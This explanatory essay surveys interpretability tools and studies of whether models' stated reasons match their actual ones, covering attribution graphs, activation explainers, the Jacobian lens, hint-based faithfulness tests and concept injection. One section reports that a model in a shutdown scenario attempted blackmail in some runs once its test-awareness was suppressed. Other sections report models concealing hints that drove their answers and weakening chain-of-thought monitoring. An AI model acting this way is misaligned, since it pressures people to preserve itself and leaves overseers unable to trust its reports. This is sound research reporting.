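Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital features make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations are partly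 right.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople".

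The intervention is essential because the arrows alone do not show how the reasons combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" receives 6 units of input from Texas ($t$), 3 from the features for naming a capital ($c$) and 1 from the shortcut ($s$). How these reasons combine depends on how much input it takes to produce the answer.

| Input needed for "Austin" | Combinations that are enough | Support, in the notation of Green and colleagues |
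|---|---|---|
| 8 | Texas and capital together | $t \cdot c$ |
| 3.5 | Texas alone, or capital and the shortcut together | $t + c \cdot s$ |

The arrows are identical in both rows, and Texas is the largest contributor in each. Removing Texas would change the answer in the first row but not in the second, so the only way to distinguish the two cases is to remove it and run the model again.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The correction terms have no interpretation, so any reasoning that passes through them is missing from the graph. Because the method takes attention as given, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*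 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this last limitation by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two word positions.

### Describing activations in sentences

Attribution graphs take expertise to read, but a natural language autoencoder describes a single activation in ordinary sentences. The one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the explainer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the rebuilder, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

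Let $h$ be the activation, $z$ the explainer's text and $R(z)$ the rebuilder's attempt. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The usual score compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{variance recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

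A score of 1 means the activation was rebuilt perfectly, and 0 means the text was no more useful than guessing the average activation. Without initial training, the explainer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the explainer whenever its text helped the rebuilder, while training the rebuilder on the explainer's latest texts. After this second stage, the pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

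The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message entirely in English. The explainer's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker from early on. The user mentioned drinking vodka, an obvious clue, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions eventually led them to confirming evidence in the training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

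The researchers also tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explainer's text suggested that the model already planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, used the rebuilder to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

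Many details in the descriptions are false. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the explainer may name a king who does not appear in the text. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were right, compared with only 28% of the claims about people or things in the text and 24% of the claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring words, because both are more often true.

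### Can false descriptions rebuild an activation?

The training objective doesn't reward true descriptions. Suppose an explainer describes every passage about dogs as a baking recipe, and every baking recipe as a passage about dogs. A rebuilder trained on these descriptions learns that "baking recipe" stands for dogs. It could then rebuild every activation perfectly from descriptions that are all false.

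Other researchers later tested something close to this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder normally and a second using starting summaries that they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. They then had a newer Claude model check the explainers' claims against 1,000 texts that neither autoencoder had trained on. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text.

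| Starting summaries | Variance recovered after training | Plausible claims, before and after the reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second explainer rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the ordinary explainer became less truthful as its score improved.

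One likely reason is that the descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last word of the text, and the false summaries still tended to quote that word correctly. An autoencoder trained on those final paragraphs alone scored 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the rebuilder learned to decode, as with the dogs and the recipes.

The test used one small model and fewer training documents than Anthropic's version. The explainer for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, although its score was lower, at 0.61. Training also removed some kinds of nonsense. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the explainer stopped including that sentence within 100 training steps. The judge compared claims with the text, so a claim it marked as false could in principle have accurately described something the model represented wrongly.

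Still, the result undermines the score as evidence that a description is true. A high score shows that a rebuilder that has learned how this explainer writes can recover information about the activation from the description. A person who reads the same words in their ordinary sense may be misled. A ledger should therefore record a description as a hypothesis until someone has checked it in another way, as the researchers did when they examined the training data behind the Russian replies.

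### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens avoids invented sentences by producing only a ranked list of words. These are the words that an activation makes the model more inclined to say, either next or later on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change in an activation at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$ would change the final layer, at that position and every later position $t'$. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 short texts:

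$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

The fraction is the rate at which the final activation changes with the earlier one. Averaging over many texts keeps a concept's general tendency to lead to a word and removes effects peculiar to one text. To read a new activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own last steps:

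$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the activation, $W_U$ turns it into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the Jacobian lens but often misses the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", it ranked "red" first from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". As with the autoencoders, a better score on the training objective did not make the tool better at revealing the model's reasons.

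The lens picks up only a small part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation for a concept by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about it, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a reportable part and a remainder. The reportable part was the best approximation using 16 lens vectors, each the direction associated with one token. It accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the concept's variance.

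They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Without any change, it said "soccer". The researchers replaced "soccer" with another sport, such as rugby, inside the model and counted a success if the new word was among the model's five most likely answers. They scaled every change to the same size.

| What they exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
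| The reportable part of each concept | 59% |
| The rest of each concept | 5% |

The 5% disappeared when Gurnee and colleagues also prevented the change from spreading into the reportable part at later layers. Some of this gap is expected, because the method selects lens vectors for their effect on the model's words. More surprisingly, the same small part also matters for silent reasoning. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in this part, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

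In another experiment, the researchers located the intermediate concepts without using the lens and again split each into a reportable part and the rest. Swapping the reportable part changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it for 28%, or only 6% when the reportable part was held fixed. The rest, which is the larger part, therefore does contribute to reasoning, but mostly by influencing the reportable part.

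This kind of swap could mislead if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "eight". Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by swapping vectors at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

Outside replication has been only partly successful. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes one attempt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written by several experts at Anthropic's invitation. In Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the test could not show that the model had taken that step. The questions may have been too easy, since they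 used pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related inside the model. The results for rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate either, perhaps because of experimental errors or a weaker model. Nanda is still convinced that models have a shared working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it.

### A refusal with two reasons

The lens can also help when a model has more than one reason for an action. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers that the executive planning to shut it down that day is having an affair. It could blackmail him or her, but it never tried to in 180 runs. While it read the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens, which suggested that it had recognised the situation as a test.

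When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore been one of its reasons for refusing, but not the only one. The model still refused in the other 167 runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. A ledger that listed only this ethical reason would be accurate for most runs but would not explain why the model never attempted blackmail in the original test.

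Nanda suggests a simpler explanation for part of the effect. The model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs, but in only 3% once the vectors were removed. What a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so the intervention may have worked by blocking those words, without removing an unstated belief.

The lens and the autoencoders sometimes disagree. For the Russian reply, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be Russian from the start of the message. At the one layer where the researchers compared the two tools, the lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The champagne test favours the autoencoder, but nobody has a similar test for most answers.

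### Using a property without naming it

A model can rely on a fact about a text even when the word for that fact doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that broke off where an adjective should come next. When they asked for the next word, the model answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top words in the lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked which part of speech should come next, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, when the next word should be a past-tense verb, the model always chose one, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time.

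The model must have used the grammatical property both times, or it could not have continued the text correctly. Asking about the property brought its name into the reportable part. The name "adjective" correctly describes the reason for the model's choice of word, but the name itself had no role in that choice. An observer who asks "why did you choose that word?" may therefore get a true answer that the model worked out only because of the question.

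Other experiments show that a word can appear in the lens without affecting the answer. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. They also gave it passages with lines of regular length and replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties.

| Task | Did the concept appear in the lens? | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
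| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None, the model goes on in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | None |
| Continue a text with regular line breaks | No | None |
| State how many characters a line has | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F becomes S |

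When the model continued the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout, but the model did not need it there, so an observer who took the readout as the reason would have been wrong. When the model broke the lines, it must have kept track of their length in some form, yet no number appeared in the readout. An empty readout therefore does not show that a reason is absent. The exchange altered only lens vectors and left the line breaks where they were, so it did not reveal the count either.

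Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model uses the reportable part when it has to state something or use it in a new way, but doesn't need it for routine tasks. They cannot yet predict whether an unfamiliar task will require the reportable part.

### Recalling a fact in one step

Many of the beliefs in a ledger would be simple facts, and the evidence is mixed on whether recalling these uses the reportable part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues count one-step recall among the tasks that don't need it. To test this, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at each word position, except those for words the model was about to say. Even with this done across a wide band of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Picking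 the right answer from a list may need less than recalling it. The same removal reduced Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Another experiment shows that one-step answers can depend on the reportable part. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" on several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words. Across the four categories tested, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

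These exchanges change which country the question is about, but they do not show why the model believes that Paris is the capital of France. Nanda explains the usual mechanism with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model combines the two names and uses them as a key to look up facts, much as a program does in a database. It retrieves several at once, including basketball and Chicago, before it reaches the words that determine which one is needed. At the end of the text, it selects the sport.

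The model does not derive "basketball" from anything else it believes at any point in this process. A tool can show that the model retrieved the fact, and from which name, but the association itself is in the weights. Nanda describes the lens as a tool that finds the variables a model uses but reveals little about how the model computes them. For a recalled fact, the "support" entry would therefore contain little beyond the subject of the question.

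### A comparison with conscious access

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea for their experiments from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the human brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it for speech, planning and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the findings a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They agree that the reportable part has several properties of such a workspace, including limited capacity and use by many different processes.

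Dehaene and Naccache's comparison of people and language models suggests which reasons a model might be able to report. They write that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. For much of the rest, people invent an interpretation, as the passersby in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study did. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a similar division in language models, though they say that nobody has documented it well enough. One sign is that a model's account of how it added two numbers can have little to do with how it did so. If they are right, a model is more likely to report correctly that it used "Texas" as an intermediate step than how it chose an adjective.

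They also point out important differences. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so the model has no episodic memory, which stores particular events and often helps people recall where they learned a fact. The reportable part cannot replace episodic memory because it holds only what the model is processing at that moment. It is also small, with about 25 lens vectors active at once, many representing aspects of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

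Dehaene and Naccache ask for tests of whether the workspace also represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge, all of which would be useful in a ledger. The first result is only suggestive. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, words such as "damn" and "fail" appeared in the lens alongside the forbidden thought. The researchers have not shown that Claude's failure to suppress the thought caused these words, since the instruction alone might have caused them.

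### From one answer to a standing belief

These tools can justify a fairly good entry for a single answer. In the Dallas example, the entry might read: "The model answered 'Austin'. It used 'Texas' to reach this answer, as shown by the change to 'Sacramento' when 'Texas' was replaced with 'California'. A direct link from Dallas also contributed. It is unknown why the model believes that Dallas is in Texas."

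In an attribution graph, the belief that Dallas is in Texas appears as an arrow between two groups of features. The graph shows that the model used the belief and how strongly, but not where the belief came from. The chain of support usually ends after a step or two, at a fact the model recalls, and tracing it further would require the training data.

The Jacobian lens also does not show how concepts are connected. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a readout cannot tell which supports which. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, although Gurnee and colleagues have built an experimental version for longer words. They used it to replace the concept of Tchaikovsky with that of Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German.

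None of the tools can list a model's beliefs, because a belief that the model is not using leaves no activation to examine. An auditor has to think of a question for each belief, and one question may not be enough. Swapping France for China worked on questions about capitals, languages and continents, which is evidence that the model uses one representation for all of them. But the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity used the law in physics problems and rejected it when checking a text. Even if a graph of each answer were accurate, neither graph would show that the answers conflict.

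An operator also cannot use these interventions to remove a belief. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the model's activations for one run but not its weights, so the model will again answer "Austin" the next time someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

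## Do a model's stated reasons match its actual reasons?

A model's stated reasons often don't match its actual reasons. A model can describe a sensible method that it did not use, and its written reasoning can leave out a hint that decided its answer. Written reasoning is a better guide to the model's actual reasons when the model can't solve the problem without it. Leading models also differ widely in how well they know how likely they are to be right, but that is a separate question.

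### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map the steps behind a single answer, to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at once:

- A rough path treated the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and put the sum near 92.
- An exact path used only the last digits. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

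The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the answer showed the rough and exact paths instead.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the 6 and the 9. It also validly proves that the sum is 95, so a ledger could list it as a good reason to believe the answer, but it would be false as a record of how the model produced that answer. If the model began to get sums wrong, an operator who trusted the explanation would look for forgotten carries, when the fault might be in the rough estimate.

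The model uses the same memorised fact about 6 and 9 in text that doesn't mention addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, this fact helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with the fact for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Other models use different methods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers.

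### An explanation is new text

A model explains an answer by predicting the next words of a conversation that now contains the arithmetic problem, the answer 95 and a request for an explanation. It does not rerun the computation that produced the answer. Its attention can still reach the activations from the earlier words, so it could in principle draw on some information about how it got the answer, but it can also write a convincing explanation without that information.

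Training does little to make the model check its own method when it explains how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Training adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, using whatever method worked. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the 1. It can predict those texts well by imitating them, even if its own method is quite different.

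Another model that saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would probably give the same explanation, so the explanation is not evidence that the first model has privileged access to its own reasoning. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, observers who had never seen the applicant's file gave much the same reasons as the participants who had.

Even a model that did consult its earlier computation would have to leave much of it out of its explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that language models process information in many components at once, while a written explanation goes through one step at a time. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and carry out a division, all in parallel. A sentence about long division would describe at most one of these.

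### Planting a hint

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model writes it first. Many researchers go further and treat it as a record of how the model reasoned. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of them treated it this way. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

The standard check is to plant a reason and see whether the model admits to it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

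1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

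If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Barez and colleagues describe early results in which models often didn't mention what had changed their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave several kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

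Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. The models changed 10,276 answers when given hints, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Some changes may not have been due to the hint, since a model that was unsure could have changed its answer anyway.

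These rates depend heavily on the judging method. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and used a panel of models only when it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
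| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably arises because the model mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds. A ledger needs the stricter standard, because a model can mention a source without relying on it. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), concludes that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's test used blunter hints, an updated model or a more generous judge.

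Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Final answers may omit the hint simply because they are shorter, but the user still gets an explanation that leaves out the decisive factor.

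### Is leaving out a reason unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint does not prove the reasoning unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models reason at greater length also raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. The 2025 version of the paper argues that any summary of a parallel computation has to leave things out, so an omission may only make the explanation incomplete.

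This is a fair defence of the reasoning that the model writes down. It is a weaker defence of a ledger that omits the item that changed the answer. If an assistant recommends a clinic because a user's note favoured it, but lists only the clinic's good reviews, every item in the list may be true and relevant. An operator who later learns that the note was forged would still not know which recommendations to withdraw.

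A model can also write a step because of a hint that its text doesn't mention. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues' work in which Claude had to multiply a cosine by 5, and the prompt suggested that the result was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and got 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would produce the suggested answer. Checking the multiplication wouldn't reveal this, because 5 times 0.8 is 4.

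### Hints that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the hint is part of the question. An assistant that reads emails and web pages is exposed to many influences that are less obvious. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompts also revealed the user's leanings, for instance that the user is liberal, either in a direct summary or through raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

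The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference and how often the reasoning stated a decision to do so. The share of silent influence is then

$$\text{silent} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{stated})$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose this in their reasoning, then $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of all answers follow the preference without disclosing it.

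All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. They left it unstated 3 to 21 percentage points more often for tool results than for user messages. Difficulty reading the cues doesn't seem to explain the results for inferred preferences. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time, and the difference remained when comparing cues they rated as equally clear.

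Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, which is close to asking for a ledger entry. With this instruction, the gap in silent influence between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent influence from user messages rose. More reasoning helped both GPT-OSS models but made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

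### Reasons that nobody planted

A planted hint is convenient because researchers know the cause in advance. For ordinary behaviour, they can test a stated reason by changing the cause it names. If that was the real cause, the model's behaviour should change too.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function call randomNum(10, 2). It said the result would be between 2 and 9, but the program returns 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had misled it, even though they don't affect what the program does.

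An investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, which is affordable for important ledger entries but not for millions of them. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the method on models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning. An AI agent predicted the effects of prompt changes no better with natural language autoencoders, or with two other tools that read activations, than from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

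### When the model needs to write it down

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these failures mostly occur on easy tasks, where a model can find the answer without writing anything and the reasoning it writes may play no part. They argue that when a model needs the text to work out the answer, the text has to contain the steps that led to it.

Barez and colleagues give an easy case, in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The model clearly did not need the step, but the step may still have contributed to the original answer, because a model often has a second route that takes over when the first is blocked.

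Jia and Mu (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong after the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
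| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kinds of planted error also differed, since only the school mathematics had altered numbers and operations. Jia and Mu therefore tried altered numbers on the harder arithmetic problems in BBH, and 64.5% of the answers were wrong. With verbal errors in school mathematics, only 6.5% were wrong, so difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error.

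A model that answers correctly after a planted error may have noticed the mistake and fixed it rather than ignored the text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason, let far fewer errors through. All three models in the study are small. The test also shows only that the text affects the answer, so the invented cosine could pass it. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3, even though the hint was the reason it wrote 0.8.

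Another version of the hint test checks whether the model reveals where its answer came from. Emmons and colleagues compared simple hints, which state the answer, with hints the model must decode. One such hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C. A model that follows the hint has to do this arithmetic somewhere.

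Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. All of them silently followed simple hints more often than they would have picked the same wrong option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some places where the model acknowledged the hint. With the arithmetic hints, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed a hint usually wrote out the decoding.

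Dhoot notes that models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to. Difficulty also varies by model. Most needed written reasoning to multiply numbers of several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Even where models could decode a hint without writing anything, they concealed it less than 30% of the time. They were therefore open on those tasks without needing to be, and further training could remove that openness.

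Written reasoning is most trustworthy for long calculations, where the text itself can serve as the record. This leaves a gap in a ledger, because a model can recall a simple fact, such as the day a clinic opens, without writing any steps. Any reasons it gives for that fact are optional, since it didn't need to write them to produce the answer.

### Does a model know how well supported its answer is?

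A model that is wrong about its reasons might still know how likely its answer is to be right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
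| A | 90% for 50 answers, 60% for the other 50 | 45 and 30 | Yes |
| B | 75% for all 100 | 75 | Yes |
| C | 95% for all 100 | 75 | No, too confident by 20 points |

Assistant A is the most useful, because its user knows which half of the answers to double-check. Assistant B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Neither assistant needs to know what any answer is based on. A separate program could calculate B's figure from a record of past results, so good calibration alone isn't evidence of introspection.

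According to Young, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Young asks whether this ability extends to reporting what influenced an answer. The addition example shows that a model can be rightly sure the answer is 95 and still misdescribe how it got there.

Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises what it doesn't know. When someone gives the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asks which sport he plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. The features behind this reply appear to be active by default when a user asks something. The researchers propose that other features, for people and topics the model knows about, suppress these default features. If so, the mechanism responds to familiarity, which is an imperfect sign of knowledge. A famous name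 could switch off the refusal even if the model doesn't know the fact the user asked for.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. The hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The firm published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

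| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model with a high guessing rate can still give few wrong answers. Suppose one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, which gives about 6 wrong answers. Another knows 40 and guesses on 11% of the rest, which gives about 7. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores the model's stated confidence. It depends both on whether a model recognises that it is unsure and on whether it answers anyway, which it may do because its training rewarded attempts. To separate the two, a tester could ask for a confidence figure with every answer, including the guesses, and check whether the guesses get lower figures.

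## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Some language models can sometimes detect when researchers change their activations, and can occasionally name the concept the researchers added. They miss most of these changes, and their success depends heavily on how they are asked. Often they seem to detect something unusual without identifying what it is or where it came from. No experiment has yet shown that a model can observe what supports one of its beliefs.

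A model's account of its own reasons is hard to check because usually nobody knows what happened inside the model. Researchers can get around this by creating an internal state themselves, much as they plant a hint in a question, and then asking the model about it.

### Putting a concept into a model

The best-known test of this kind is concept injection, which Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried on nine Claude models. It is a form of steering and works as follows:

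1. Take a word, such as "dust". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words in the same prompt. The result is a vector $v$ that stands for the concept.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials.
3. At one layer, add the vector to the model's activations $h$ while it reads the question and writes its reply. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength:

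$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

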